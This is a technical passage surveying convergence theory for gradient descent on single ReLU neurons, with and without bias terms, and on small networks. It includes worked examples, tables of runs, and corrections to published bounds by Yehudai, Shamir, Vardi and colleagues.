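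That step count is high mostly because the estimate of the gradient's length is crude. The previous section bounded the squared gradient by E‖x‖² times the active error, which allows step sizes η up to 1/E‖x‖². Each step then multiplies the squared distance to v by at most 1 − ηρ, and the ten-dimensional example needs about 4,200 steps. Gradient descent is faster still in practice. Near v, the Hessian for Gaussian inputs is half the identity matrix, so with step size 1 the distance, not just its square, halves at each step.

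A random start w lies within distance 1 of v when ‖w‖² < 2w·v. If w is very short, ‖w‖² is negligible compared with w·v, so the condition is nearly w·v > 0, which has probability ½. Yehudai and Shamir state that if each weight starts as a Gaussian with standard deviation τ ≤ 1/(d√2), then ‖w − v‖² ≤ 1 − 2τ²d with probability greater than ½ − ¼τd − 1.2^(−d).

The coefficient ¼ is too small, because the proof applies a bound on the error function in the wrong direction. At d = 100 and τ = 0.005 the formula gives 0.375, but the true probability is about 0.23. A coefficient of 0.8 fixes this step. The mistake matters little for gradient descent, which only needs the distance to be below 1. In this example, that happens with probability about 0.40. In either case the probability tends to ½ as τd goes to zero in high dimension.

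This argument requires the initial weight vector w to be much shorter than usual. With the common choice of variance 1/d for each weight, w has length about 1 and is nearly perpendicular to v, so its distance from v is about 1.41. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir later raised the success probability from ½ to nearly 1.

Yehudai and Shamir's proof is harder for stochastic gradient descent because a random step might leave the ball. They bound the drift over blocks of about 1/η steps, where η is the step size, using Azuma's inequality, a tail bound for sums of random terms that have mean zero given the past. To reach squared distance ε, this argument needs η proportional to ε², and therefore on the order of (1/ε²) log(1/ε) steps.

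If the labels are noiseless and no input is longer than B, however, each step of stochastic gradient descent with η ≤ 1/B² either moves w closer to v or leaves it in place. Frei, Cao and Gu prove this in *Agnostic Learning of a Single Neuron with Gradient Descent* and use it to show that, starting from zero, w reaches loss ε after on the order of 1/ε examples.

### The exact loss for Gaussian inputs

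For standard Gaussian inputs the average in the loss has a closed form. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, write it out, crediting Cho and Saul with the main integral. For one neuron it becomes

F(w) = ¼‖w‖² + ¼‖v‖² − (1/2π) ‖w‖ ‖v‖ h(θ), with h(θ) = sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ,

and the gradient is

∇F(w) = ½w − (1/2π) [‖v‖ sin θ · w/‖w‖ + (π − θ) v].

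The function h falls from π at θ = 0 to 1 at a right angle and 0 at θ = π. Take v = (1, 0) and w = (0, 0.5). The loss is 0.0625 + 0.25 − 0.0796 = 0.233 and the gradient is (−0.25, 0.09), so a descent step moves w to the right and slightly down. Gradient descent with step size 1 gives the following run:

| Step | w | Length of w | Angle to v | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0.50) | 0.50 | 90° | 0.233 |
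| 1 | (0.25, 0.41) | 0.48 | 59° | 0.158 |
| 2 | (0.53, 0.32) | 0.62 | 31° | 0.075 |
| 3 | (0.75, 0.20) | 0.78 | 15° | 0.025 |
| 4 | (0.87, 0.11) | 0.88 | 7° | 0.007 |

The start is at distance 1.12 from v, outside the ball that the previous argument requires, and the run still converges.

The formula also holds, up to a constant factor, for any spherically symmetric input distribution, meaning one that doesn't change when the inputs are rotated. Under such a distribution, an input's direction is uniform and independent of its length. The squared error scales with the square of the length, so the loss is the Gaussian loss multiplied by E‖x‖²/d. Gradient flow therefore follows the same paths as in the Gaussian case, at a different speed.

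The spread condition is sufficient but not necessary. Inputs spread uniformly over the unit circle in two dimensions violate it because they have no density near the origin, but their loss is exactly half the Gaussian loss.

### Spherically symmetric inputs and nearly certain success

With ‖v‖ = 1, the gradient formula turns gradient flow into two equations, one for the angle and one for the length:

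dθ/dt = −(π − θ) sin θ / (2π‖w‖),

d‖w‖/dt = ½ (h(θ)/π − ‖w‖).

The angle between w and v never grows, because the gradient's only component perpendicular to w comes from the term in v, and a descent step turns w towards v. For Gaussian inputs, the angle also never grows under gradient descent with any step size up to 2, because the next point is then a combination of w and v with non-negative coefficients. Yehudai and Shamir prove the result for gradient flow without the closed formula, by pairing each input with its mirror image across w.

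The length of w moves towards h(θ)/π. Since θ never grows, h(θ) never falls, so the length can't drop below the smaller of its starting value and h(θ(0))/π. Unless w starts exactly opposite v, this bound is positive and gradient flow never reaches the origin.

Yehudai and Shamir's condition for a growing length is wrong in places. Their lemma implies that, at a right angle, a length of at most ½ does not shrink, but in the run above it falls from 0.50 to 0.48. They averaged over the unit circle without the factor that converts a coordinate into an angle. The correct threshold at a right angle is 1/π ≈ 0.32. The theorem built on the lemma still holds, because its proof needs only some positive threshold for each angle below π.

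That theorem assumes spherically symmetric inputs that satisfy the spread condition. If gradient flow starts with 0 < ‖w(0)‖ ≤ 2 and an angle to v of at most π − ε, then the squared distance to v decays at least as fast as e^(−λt), with λ = (α⁴β / 8√2) sin³(ε/8). A Gaussian start with variance 1/d for each weight has length at most 2 and angle at most 3π/4 with probability at least 1 − e^(−cd) for some constant c > 0. Gradient flow therefore succeeds from almost every such start in high dimension. The ball argument does not cover these starts.

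The guaranteed rate is again much slower than the actual one. For Gaussian inputs and ε = π/4, λ is about 0.00003, while the squared distance to v decays like e^(−t) near v.

### The origin

At w = 0 the loss is ¼, and the gradient formula does not apply because θ is undefined. As w approaches zero from a direction u at angle θ to v, the gradient tends to −(1/2π)[sin θ · u + (π − θ)v]. This limit is zero when u = −v, so the origin is Clarke stationary.

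The origin is a stationary point only under the weaker definition. The one-sided slope of the loss there in direction u is −h(θ)/(2π), which is −½ towards v, zero towards −v, and negative in every other direction. The origin is therefore neither directionally stationary nor a local minimum.

Gradient flow can still converge to the origin. On the ray opposite v the gradient is ½w, so a run that starts at −av stays on the ray and shrinks to the origin. The ray has zero volume, but runs that start close to it come near the origin before they turn. With v = (1, 0), w₀ = (−1, 0.1) and step size 1, the weight vector shrinks for six steps to (−0.013, 0.018), moves to (0.07, 0.12) at the next step, and is within 0.16 of v at step ten. At step five the loss is 0.25, the same as for the zero neuron, and the gradient has length only 0.02.

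Even with ideal inputs, a small gradient doesn't guarantee a small loss unless the angle between w and v is also bounded away from π. When w is near the origin and points at a small angle δ from −v, the gradient's length is about δ²/(2π). At δ = 0.1 that is 0.0016, while the loss is 0.25. The inner product ∇F(w)·(w − v) is about δ³/(3π) near the origin in this direction, so the cube in Yehudai and Shamir's bound is unavoidable and only the constant in front could be improved.

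### Gaussian inputs with non-zero mean

Without symmetric inputs, the angle between the learned vector and the true one may not shrink steadily. Yehudai and Shamir ran gradient descent with step size 0.001 on two-dimensional Gaussian inputs with unit variance and mean (0, 1). The true vector was v = (1, 0), and the runs started at (−1, 1), (−1, 0.5) and (−1, 0). All three reached v, but the angle rose at first, and over the experiment it appeared to take every value between 0 and π.

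A calculation explains the rise. On the ray opposite v, at w = −av, the gradient for these inputs is a(−0.5, 0.40). If the inputs had mean zero, the second entry would be zero and gradient flow on the ray could not leave it. With the shifted mean, a descent step moves w downwards across the ray. If a run starts above the ray and crosses it, the angle between w and v reaches π on the way to v.

A proof that keeps the angle safely below π therefore can't work here, although gradient descent succeeds. The distance to v also keeps shrinking at the crossing. At w = (−1, 0) the inner product ∇F(w)·(w − v) is 1, whereas Yehudai and Shamir's lower bound is zero, because they discard the inputs on which w is active and v is not. Those inputs provide all of the pull towards v at that point. The difficulty is near the origin, where their pull vanishes along with the neuron's outputs.

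### Activations without a flat part

This geometry is unnecessary if the activation's slope is at least some γ > 0 everywhere. Each input then contributes at least γ²((w − v)·x)² to the inner product, whichever side of the boundaries it lies on. This bound doesn't depend on any angle, so Yehudai and Shamir's theorem for such activations allows any starting point.

Sigmoid activations fall in between, because they always increase but their slope approaches zero for large arguments. For bounded inputs, Frei and colleagues prove that gradient descent reaches loss ε in on the order of 1/ε steps, without the spread condition. For heavy-tailed inputs, their bound on the running time can grow exponentially in 1/ε, because the sigmoid's slope decays exponentially and rare large inputs contribute almost no gradient.

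Gradient descent can fail even on good inputs if the activation goes up and down. Yehudai and Shamir cite an earlier result by Shamir for periodic activations and Gaussian inputs. If v is a random unit vector, the variance of the gradient at any fixed w is exponentially small in d, so the gradient barely depends on v. With exponentially small noise, the path of a gradient method no longer depends on v unless the method runs for exponentially many steps.

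### Starting at exactly zero

Before Yehudai and Shamir's work, the main convergence theorem for learning a ReLU neuron covered gradient descent started at the origin. In *Learning ReLUs via Gradient Descent*, Soltanolkotabi (2017) minimises the average squared error, without the factor ½, over n Gaussian inputs with noiseless labels. After each step he projects w onto a set that encodes prior knowledge about v, such as sparsity. With step size 1, the distance from w to v after τ steps is at most 2^(−τ)‖v‖, with probability at least 1 − 9e^(−γn) for a constant γ. The required n is proportional to a measure of how much freedom the prior knowledge leaves, so n can be smaller than d.

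The theorem depends on how the ReLU's derivative is defined at zero. Soltanolkotabi replaces the derivative with an expression in 1 + sgn(w·x), and since sgn(0) = 0, every example counts in the first step from w = 0. That step moves w to twice the sample average of yx, which is close to v because E[yx] = v/2 for Gaussian inputs.

His formula, as printed, also doubles the true gradient once w is non-zero. With step size 1, an update near v would then roughly reverse the error w − v without shrinking it. The ordinary gradient of his loss removes most of the error in one step, so the theorem makes sense only with that gradient.

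Starting from zero can also work without Gaussian inputs. The origin is at distance 1 from v, and on noiseless data gradient descent with a suitable step size never increases that distance. With σ′(0) = 1 the run leaves zero, and its angle to v therefore can't exceed π/2 afterwards. Frei and colleagues use this to prove convergence for bounded inputs that satisfy the spread condition, without assuming symmetry or showing that the angle shrinks. Their argument covers off-centre inputs like those in the experiment above if the inputs are bounded, but only when the run starts from zero.

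The same distance argument applies when several neurons fit the data perfectly. Let w* be the shortest of them. If gradient flow from zero converges to a perfect fit, its limit is no further from w* than the origin is, and so has length at most 2‖w*‖. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, prove this bound under the convention σ′(0) > 0 and give an example in which the limit is not w*. In the example, the inputs are (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, 5, 5), with labels 16, 18 and 0, and the shortest perfect neuron is (5, −1, 0).

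Gradient flow begins by raising the second weight, which makes the third input active although its label is 0. The error on that input pushes the third weight below zero. The second weight later falls, and once its sum with the third weight reaches zero, the third input becomes inactive and the third weight freezes between −0.22 and −0.2. Freezing ruins training on the axis data, but here the loss still ends at zero. It only changes which perfect neuron gradient flow finds. For strictly increasing activations, Vardi and Shamir show that whenever gradient flow converges to a perfect fit, it ends at the perfect neuron closest to its start.

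### Two neurons

With one neuron and Gaussian inputs, the landscape has a single bad stationary point, where the loss has a kink. Adding a second neuron creates bad stationary points where the loss is smooth. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, study a network that outputs σ(w₁·x) + σ(w₂·x). The labels come from a network of the same form with unit vectors v₁ and v₂ at an angle of at most 90°. They show that every stationary point at which both w₁ and w₂ are non-zero is either a global minimum, with the weights equal to v₁ and v₂ in some order, or a strict saddle.

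This settles, for angles up to 90°, Tian's 2017 conjecture that every local minimum of the two-neuron loss is global. Tian's analysis relied on an inequality checked only numerically.

The saddle that matters most for training has both neurons pointing along the bisector of v₁ and v₂. They then act as one neuron, and the loss is stationary when their lengths add up to the best length for a single neuron in that direction. When v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular, this total is 1.51 and the loss is 0.089, compared with 0.66 for a network that always outputs zero. Any split of the total length gives another saddle, so these points form a line segment. Other saddles have the neurons pointing against the bisector, on opposite sides of the origin, or out of the plane of v₁ and v₂.

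Gradient flow from small initial weights first approaches the bisector saddle. While both weight vectors are short, they barely affect each other, and each turns towards the bisector, the direction that correlates best with the labels. They then grow until they nearly reach the saddle, where the gradient is close to zero and the loss stays level for a while. Along the most unstable direction at the saddle, the neurons separate within the plane, one moving towards v₁ and the other towards v₂. For perpendicular v₁ and v₂, a displacement in this direction grows at a rate of 0.60, twice the rate for a separation out of the plane.

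Li and colleagues prove that gradient flow converges to a global minimum from almost every starting point of any size. The loss is twice differentiable at these saddles, unlike in the flat regions of the one-point example, so the theory of strict saddles applies. They also prove that neither weight vector reaches zero in finite time, which is necessary because the loss is not differentiable when a weight vector is zero.

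The delay at the saddle depends on how far apart the two neurons start in the direction v₁ − v₂. For a small random start of fixed scale, theory and experiment both suggest that the delay grows like ½ log d, where d is the dimension. In the experiments, the time from leaving the saddle to reaching the minimum hardly changed with d.

Larger networks do have bad local minima, even with Gaussian inputs and noiseless labels. Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent on networks of up to 20 neurons, with labels from a network of the same size whose weight vectors were perpendicular unit vectors. They stopped each run when the gradient for every neuron had length at most 10⁻⁹. At some of the stopping points, the loss was far from zero and the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian was clearly positive. They then used a Taylor expansion, with error bounds checked in exact arithmetic, to prove that a local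 minimum lies nearby. The smallest network where they found one had six neurons. That minimum has a loss of at least 0.025 and lies within about 10⁻⁷ of the computed point.

Of 1,000 random starts at each size, 0.3% ended at a bad local minimum with six neurons, 35% with ten and 94% with twenty. With fewer than six neurons, gradient descent always seemed to reach a global minimum, though this is an observation, not a proof. When the trained network had one more neuron than the network that produced the labels, the failure rate fell to 0.1% for ten true neurons and 49% for nineteen. With two or more extra neurons, Safran and Shamir found no bad local minima at any size they tried.

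## A neuron with a bias term, where bad stationary points fill a whole region

Neurons in practice usually have a bias, a trainable number b added to the weighted sum, which makes the output σ(w·x + b). For inputs spread uniformly over a ball around the origin, a neuron without a bias has one bad stationary point, the origin, and gradient flow avoids it from almost every starting point. In *Learning a Single Neuron with Bias Using Gradient Descent*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir prove that with a bias and the same inputs, the bad stationary points fill a region of positive volume. For some true neurons, gradient flow heads there with probability close to ½.

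### The bias as an extra input

A bias is the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. Write X = (x, 1) for the extended input, W = (w, b) for the learned neuron and V = (v, b*) for the true one. Then w·x + b = W·X, and the loss is

F(W) = ½ E[(σ(W·X) − σ(V·X))²].

A neuron with a bias in d dimensions is a neuron without one in d + 1 dimensions, so every earlier result that holds for all input distributions still applies. On noiseless data, gradient descent with step size at most 1/E‖X‖² never moves away from V. At a stationary point, the neuron fits every active input exactly.

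The convergence proofs for spread-out inputs do not apply with a bias term. The spread condition requires some density around the origin in every two-dimensional projection, but the last entry of X is always 1. If W and V differ only in their biases, they span a plane that contains the bias axis. The projections of all the inputs onto that plane lie on a straight line at distance 1 from the origin, so they have no density in the plane, however well the original inputs x are spread.

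A bias also changes the geometry. The neuron is active on the inputs whose component along w exceeds −b/‖w‖, which we call its threshold. Without biases, every threshold is zero, and the active sets of two neurons overlap unless their weight vectors point in opposite directions. Biases allow the active sets to be disjoint for a wide range of directions. If a neuron's threshold is greater than the length of the longest input, the neuron is inactive on every input.

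### A cone where the loss is flat

Suppose the inputs fill a ball of radius r around the origin, with a density that stays above some positive constant throughout the ball. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir prove that, leaving aside the origin W = 0, where the loss has no gradient, there are exactly two sets of stationary points:

- the true neuron, W = V;
- every W with b ≤ −r‖w‖.

The second set is a cone with its tip at the origin, centred on the negative bias axis. In the cone the neuron outputs zero on every input, so the loss is F(0) = ½ E[σ(V·X)²]. Points strictly inside the cone are local minima because the loss is constant around them.

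There are no others, because outside the cone the neuron is active on a set of inputs with positive volume, and fitting all of them exactly requires W = V.

The paper's statement allows the inputs to fill only part of the ball, and then the list is incomplete. For example, if the inputs fill only the left half of the ball, a neuron pointing to the right is inactive on all of them whenever its threshold is at least 0, so the region of bad stationary points is larger than the cone.

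Gaussian inputs are unbounded, so any neuron with nonzero weights is active on some of them, and the gradient in the cone is tiny instead of zero. For example, if the inputs are standard Gaussian, the true neuron has a unit weight vector and no bias, and the learned neuron has a perpendicular unit weight vector and bias −5, then the gradient has length about 3 × 10⁻⁷ while the loss is 0.25. The learned neuron is active on only one input in 3.5 million, so stochastic gradient descent would typically draw millions of examples before its first update. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir remark that on finite-precision machines such points behave essentially like stationary ones.

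Wider networks with biases have flat regions of the same kind. Cheridito, Jentzen and Rossmannek (2021), in *Landscape analysis for shallow neural networks*, classify the stationary points of ReLU networks with one hidden layer, a single input distributed uniformly over an interval, and a non-constant affine target function. They prove that every hidden neuron is inactive at a non-global local minimum, except in edge cases where a neuron's boundary lies exactly at an end of the interval. When every hidden neuron is inactive, the network's output is constant. These non-global minima exist for any number of neurons, all have the same loss, and form one connected set. They do not occur with a leaky ReLU.

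### Starting inside the cone

Gradient descent that starts in the cone never moves. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir draw every entry of W, including the bias, uniformly from [−1, 1] and the inputs uniformly from a ball of radius ε. They show that gradient descent then stays at its starting point with probability greater than ½ − ε√d. The vector w has length at most √d, so w·x is at most ε√d, and any bias below −ε√d makes the neuron inactive on every input. For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, the lower bound on this probability is 0.4.

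This failure depends on tiny inputs, which let the bias dominate the sum w·x + b. With d = 100 and inputs filling the unit ball, w would typically have length 5.8, so the cone would require a bias below −5.8, but the bias lies in [−1, 1]. If the weights and bias are instead independent Gaussians with the same variance and r = 1, the starting point lies in the cone with probability ¼ for d = 1 but only about 0.005 for d = 10.

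Starting the bias at zero, as practitioners often do, rules out this failure, because a neuron with zero bias and non-zero weights is always outside the cone.

### Sliding towards the cone from outside

A run that starts outside the cone can still converge to it. To see this in one dimension, let x be uniform on [−1, 1] and let the true neuron be max(0, x − 0.5), so that V = (1, −0.5). The true neuron is non-zero on a quarter of the inputs, and the zero neuron has loss

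F(0) = ½ × ½ ∫ (x − 0.5)² dx from 0.5 to 1 = 1/96 ≈ 0.0104.

If gradient flow starts at w = −1 and b = 0, the learned neuron initially outputs −x for negative x and 0 for positive x, so it is active only on inputs with label 0. The initial loss is 0.0938 and the gradient is (−1/6, ¼), so the weight rises towards zero and the bias falls. Both changes lower the neuron's outputs on the inputs where it is active.

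Write s for the threshold −b/|w|, so that the neuron is active for x < −s. Integrating the gradient formula gives

ds/dt = (1 − s)²(s² + 2s + 3)/12.

The threshold rises from 0 towards 1, where the neuron becomes inactive everywhere. Its speed is proportional to the square of its distance from 1, so that distance shrinks only like 2/t and never reaches 0. The weights approach (−0.556, −0.556), which lies on the edge of the cone. At t = 100 the neuron is active on about 1% of the inputs, the gradient has length 0.00009, and the loss exceeds F(0) by less than 0.000001. Any start with a negative weight and zero bias behaves the same way, so in this example a random start with zero bias fails with probability ½.

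Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir prove a similar result in d dimensions. The inputs are uniform on a ball of radius r, the true weight vector is (1, 0, …, 0), and the true bias is −r(1 − 1/(2d²)), so the true neuron is non-zero only on a thin cap whose edge is about 1/d radians from one pole of the ball. The learned neuron starts with zero bias and a weight vector in a uniformly random direction. With probability at least ½ minus a term that vanishes as d grows, gradient flow does not converge to the global minimum.

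No input activates both neurons if the angle between w and v exceeds 90° by at least 1/d radians. In high dimension, the angle between v and a random w differs from 90° by about 1/√d radians, which is much more than 1/d, so nearly all directions more than 90° from v meet this condition. For d = 100, a random w meets it with probability about 0.46.

From such a start, the gradient doesn't depend on V at all, because no active input has a non-zero label. The symmetry of the inputs makes the gradient in w point along w, so w shrinks without turning while the bias falls below zero. The active set therefore only shrinks, and it never reaches the cap. Throughout the run,

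F(W) = F(0) + ½ E[σ(W·X)²],

so the loss never drops below F(0). The length of the starting vector has no effect on the outcome.

### How bad the trap is

This failure can be harmless, as the authors point out. On the cap, the true neuron's output is at most r/(2d²), and the cap has exponentially small probability, so the zero neuron is almost as good as the true one. For d = 10 and r = 1, F(0) is below 10⁻¹⁶ and the true neuron is non-zero on about one input in a trillion, so no realistic sample would contain an input on which the two neurons differ.

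They then change the distribution so that the trap costs something. Half of the probability is now uniform on the part of the cap with x₁ > r − r/(4d²), and the other half is uniform on the rest of the ball. The run itself is the same as before, because its active inputs all lie outside the cap, where the distribution is still uniform. But the final neuron now outputs zero on half of the inputs where the true output is at least r/(4d²). The loss at the trap is therefore at least r²/(64d⁴), which grows without limit as r increases. (The paper gives a lower bound of order r/d². That is too large unless r is at least of order d², because the true output never exceeds r/(2d²) and the loss therefore cannot exceed r²/(8d⁴).)

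The one-dimensional example does not require a special distribution. The true neuron is non-zero on a quarter of the inputs, and gradient flow started from a negative weight does not learn the neuron's values on any of them.

Guo and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Agnostic Learning of Arbitrary ReLU Activation under Gaussian Marginals*, prove that when the labels are arbitrary and the bias is strongly negative, no efficient algorithm in a class that includes many variants of gradient descent achieves a constant-factor guarantee.

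### Starting below the loss of the zero neuron

Every bad stationary point, including the origin, has loss F(0). So a run that starts with a lower loss and never increases it can't reach any of them. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir use this to prove a convergence theorem with a rate.

They assume that the extended inputs have length at most c, and that the inputs are not concentrated in thin slabs: the component of x in any direction falls in any given interval of length ℓ with probability at most c′ℓ. The constants c and c′ are at least 1, and V has length 1. If F(W₀) ≤ F(0) − δ for some δ > 0, then gradient descent with step size η ≤ γ/c⁴ satisfies

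‖W_t − V‖² ≤ (1 − γη)^t ‖W₀ − V‖², with γ = δ³ / (432 (‖W₀‖ + 2)³ c⁸ c′²).

The theorem doesn't require spherical symmetry or any density near the origin. Its proof begins by expanding the square in the loss:

F(W) = F(0) + ½ E[σ(W·X)²] − E[σ(W·X) σ(V·X)].

Only the last term, which we call the overlap, can bring the loss below F(0). If F(W) ≤ F(0) − δ, the overlap is at least δ. Each product in it is at most c²‖W‖, so both neurons are active together with probability at least δ/(c²‖W‖). The failing runs in the previous examples had zero overlap.

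Next, each input on which both neurons are active contributes ((W − V)·X)² to the inner product ∇F(W)·(W − V). This contribution is close to zero when X is nearly perpendicular to W − V, but such inputs lie in a thin slab. By the slab condition, removing them leaves at least a third of the lower bound on the shared probability. Together these facts give ∇F(W)·(W − V) ≥ γ‖W − V‖², so a short enough step brings W closer to V.

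For the argument to repeat, the loss must stay below F(0) − δ at the next step. This is difficult to show because the gradient jumps at the origin. However, a loss below F(0) − δ implies ‖W‖ ≥ δ/c², so the run stays away from the origin, in a region where the gradient changes at a bounded rate. Sufficiently short steps therefore never increase the loss.

A simpler argument works because the descent inequality holds for noiseless labels even across the origin. Gradient descent with any step size η up to 1/E‖X‖² therefore never increases the loss, and each step multiplies the squared distance to V by at most 1 − γη. These step sizes can be much larger than γ/c⁴.

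In the one-dimensional example, a start at w = 0.1 and b = 0 has loss

0.0104 + 0.0008 − 0.0052 = 0.0060,

where the three terms are F(0), the learned neuron's own squared output and the overlap. This is below F(0), so gradient descent converges to V. With step size 0.75, the first step goes to (0.127, 0.028) and lowers the loss to 0.0045. The bias initially moves away from its target of −0.5, but the distance to V still shrinks, from 1.030 to 1.021.

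The following starts show what the condition does and does not settle:

| Start (w, b) | Starting loss | Limit of gradient flow | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −0.6) | 0.0104 | the start itself | 0.0104 |
| (−1, 0) | 0.0938 | (−0.556, −0.556) | 0.0104 |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.0060 | (1, −0.5) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.0417 | (1, −0.5) | 0 |

The last row shows that a starting loss below F(0) is sufficient but not necessary. The run starts at (1, 0), at distance 0.5 from V, and this distance never grows, so the run cannot reach the part of the cone with w ≤ 0. Near the part with w > 0, the few active inputs are close to x = 1, where the true output is about 0.5, and their errors push the neuron away from the cone.

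The guaranteed rate is extremely slow. For the start (0.1, 0), after rescaling V to length 1, γ is about 7 × 10⁻¹³. The bound then guarantees that the squared distance halves within about 6 × 10²⁴ steps at the paper's step size, or about 10¹² steps at step size 0.75. Near V, it actually halves about every 140 steps at step size 0.75.

Even that is slow for a problem with two parameters. Near V, only inputs between 0.5 and 1 are active, and raising the weight while lowering the bias barely changes the output on such a short interval. The Hessian's eigenvalues at V are 0.393 and 0.0033, and gradient descent spends most of the run moving along the eigenvector with the smaller eigenvalue.

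### When a small random start is low enough

The expansion of the loss also shows how to find a start below F(0). If W is short, its own squared output is proportional to ‖W‖² while the overlap is proportional to ‖W‖. Let W = ρU with U of length 1. Then the loss is below F(0) exactly when

ρ < 2 E[σ(U·X) σ(V·X)] / E[σ(U·X)²].

So any starting direction with a positive overlap works if the starting vector is short enough. In the one-dimensional example with U = (1, 0), the limit on its length is 0.625.

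Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir bound the overlap from below for random directions. They assume that the original inputs x satisfy the spread condition with constants α and β, that the extended inputs have length at most c, that the learned bias starts at zero, and that the true bias is not too negative:

−b*/‖v‖ ≤ α sin(π/8)/4 ≈ 0.096α.

If the angle between w and v is at most 135°, then

F(W) ≤ F(0) + ½c²‖W‖² − M‖W‖, with M = α⁴β sin³(π/8)/(256c).

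Choosing ‖W‖ = M/c² puts the loss at least M²/(2c²) below F(0). In high dimension, the angle exceeds 135° only with exponentially small probability. Together with the thin-slab condition, these two facts imply that gradient descent converges to V with probability at least 1 − e^(−κd) for some constant κ > 0.

The theorem requires a much shorter starting vector than necessary. For inputs uniform on the unit disc and a true neuron without bias, its length must be below 0.00005. The exact limit is 0.64 for a starting vector perpendicular to v, and about 0.10 at the worst permitted angle, 135°.

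The guaranteed rate also worsens quickly as the dimension d grows. If the inputs have length about √d while α, β and c′ stay fixed, then γ shrinks like d⁻¹⁰ at this starting length, so the bound on the number of steps is polynomial in d but very large. *Agnostic Learning of General ReLU Activation Using Gradient Descent* (Awasthi, Tang and Vijayaraghavan, 2022) removes the dependence of γ on the dimension for Gaussian inputs and extends the argument to arbitrary labels.

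The theorem does not hold without the limit on the true bias. In the one-dimensional example, −b*/‖v‖ = 0.5 and α cannot exceed 1, so the condition is not met, and half of all random starts with zero bias fail. The paper shows that the limit is tight up to a constant factor. For inputs uniform on a ball, there are true neurons with −b*/‖v‖ just below 2α for which gradient flow fails with probability close to ½.

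For Gaussian inputs, however, a very negative true bias also makes the trap cheap. The following values are for a true neuron with a unit weight vector and a start perpendicular to v with zero bias, which is close to what a random start gives in high dimension:

| True bias b* | Longest start with loss below F(0) | F(0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 0.13 | 0.038 |
| −2 | 0.014 | 0.0029 |
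| −3 | 0.0006 | 0.0001 |

As the bias falls, the starting vector has to be much shorter, but the zero neuron's loss also gets smaller. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir conclude that for Gaussian inputs and any fixed accuracy ε, either gradient descent from a suitable small starting vector converges to V with high probability, or the zero neuron's loss is below ε. This reasoning fails when many inputs lie where the true neuron is barely active, as in the modified ball distribution.

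Random-feature methods fix a set of random nonlinear functions and train only the coefficients that combine them. Earlier work proved that, for Gaussian inputs, these methods cannot approximate even a single ReLU neuron unless the number of features is exponential in d. That proof relies on the neuron having a non-zero bias. The convergence theorem completes the comparison with neural networks by showing that gradient descent on one neuron can find a target neuron with a bias.

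### Starting close to the true neuron

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir prove a second convergence theorem by extending the pie-slice argument of Yehudai and Shamir. It assumes a true bias of at least zero, a true weight vector of length 1, and spherically symmetric inputs that are well spread over a fairly large radius. If W₀ lies within distance 1 of V and its bias is non-negative, the squared distance to V shrinks geometrically, at a rate that doesn't depend on W₀. The inputs can be unbounded, as long as E‖x‖⁴ is finite.

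With biases, the two neurons' boundary lines no longer meet at the origin, so the region where both neurons are active starts further out and shrinks as the thresholds rise. The main work in the proof is bounding the learned threshold −b/‖w‖, which is large near the cone. The bound holds because, when w is short, a gradient descent step raises the bias if it is zero or slightly positive and lengthens w if the bias is negative. Gradient descent therefore can't drift into the region where w is short and the bias is negative.

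These conditions are hard to meet. For standard Gaussian inputs, the spread radius α has to be about 4.5, where the two-dimensional density β is only 6 × 10⁻⁶, and the rate is proportional to β. The condition on the starting point is also harder to meet than a low starting loss. With zero initial bias, W₀ is within distance 1 of V only if 2w·v − ‖w‖² > b*², so starts with very small ‖w‖ fail unless the true bias b* is zero or very close to it. For larger b*, the learned bias has to start near the true bias, which is unknown.

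### Back to neurons without a bias

The argument from the starting loss also improves the results for neurons without a bias. Their only bad stationary point is the origin, which has loss F(0), and a small initial weight vector in almost any direction has a lower loss. For inputs that satisfy the spread condition but lack spherical symmetry, the proven probability of success therefore rises from about ½, shown by Yehudai and Shamir, to at least 1 − e^(−κd). Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir note that this holds whether or not the learned neuron has a trainable bias.

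This also avoids the obstacle that Yehudai and Shamir found with off-centre Gaussian inputs, where the angle between w and v can reach π on the way to v. When w lies on the ray opposite v, no input activates both neurons, so the overlap is zero and the loss is at least F(0). A run therefore cannot cross that ray if it starts with a loss below F(0) and its loss never increases. The runs that did cross it must have started above F(0).

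## Arbitrary labels and gradient descent on the squared loss

Every convergence proof so far assumes that some neuron reproduces the labels exactly, which is rarely true of real labels. Suppose instead that the pairs (x, y) come from any joint distribution. Let OPT be the lowest loss of any neuron, and let w* be a neuron that attains it. The learner receives random examples and must output a weight vector whose loss is comparable to OPT. Learning theorists call this agnostic learning, or learning with adversarial label noise, because the guarantee must hold even if an opponent chose the labels.

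Recovering w* is no longer a sensible goal. If the inputs 1 and −1 are equally likely and both have label 1, the neurons w = 1 and w = −1 both attain the lowest loss, ¼, and they point in opposite directions. Matching OPT to within a small ε is a well-defined goal, but it is computationally hard even for Gaussian inputs, as the next section explains. The usual aim is therefore a constant-factor guarantee,

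F(w) ≤ C·OPT + ε,

with C independent of the dimension. Such a guarantee is useful only if OPT is much smaller than the loss of the zero neuron, which otherwise meets it without any training. When OPT is small, the guarantee does tie the learned neuron to w*. Write G(w) = ½ E[(σ(w·x) − σ(w*·x))²] for the loss that w would have if w* had produced the labels. The triangle inequality gives √G(w) ≤ √F(w) + √OPT, so a neuron with loss 4·OPT has G(w) ≤ 9·OPT.

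Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Learning a Single Neuron with Adversarial Label Noise*, proved under a hardness assumption about XOR formulas that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a squared loss within any constant factor of the optimum for every input distribution.

### Two data points and a strict local minimum

Take two equally likely data points, x = 1 with label 1 and x = −1 with label K > 1. No neuron fits both, since its output is positive on at most one of them. The loss is

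F(w) = ¼[(w − 1)² + K²] for w > 0, and F(w) = ¼[1 + (|w| − K)²] for w < 0.

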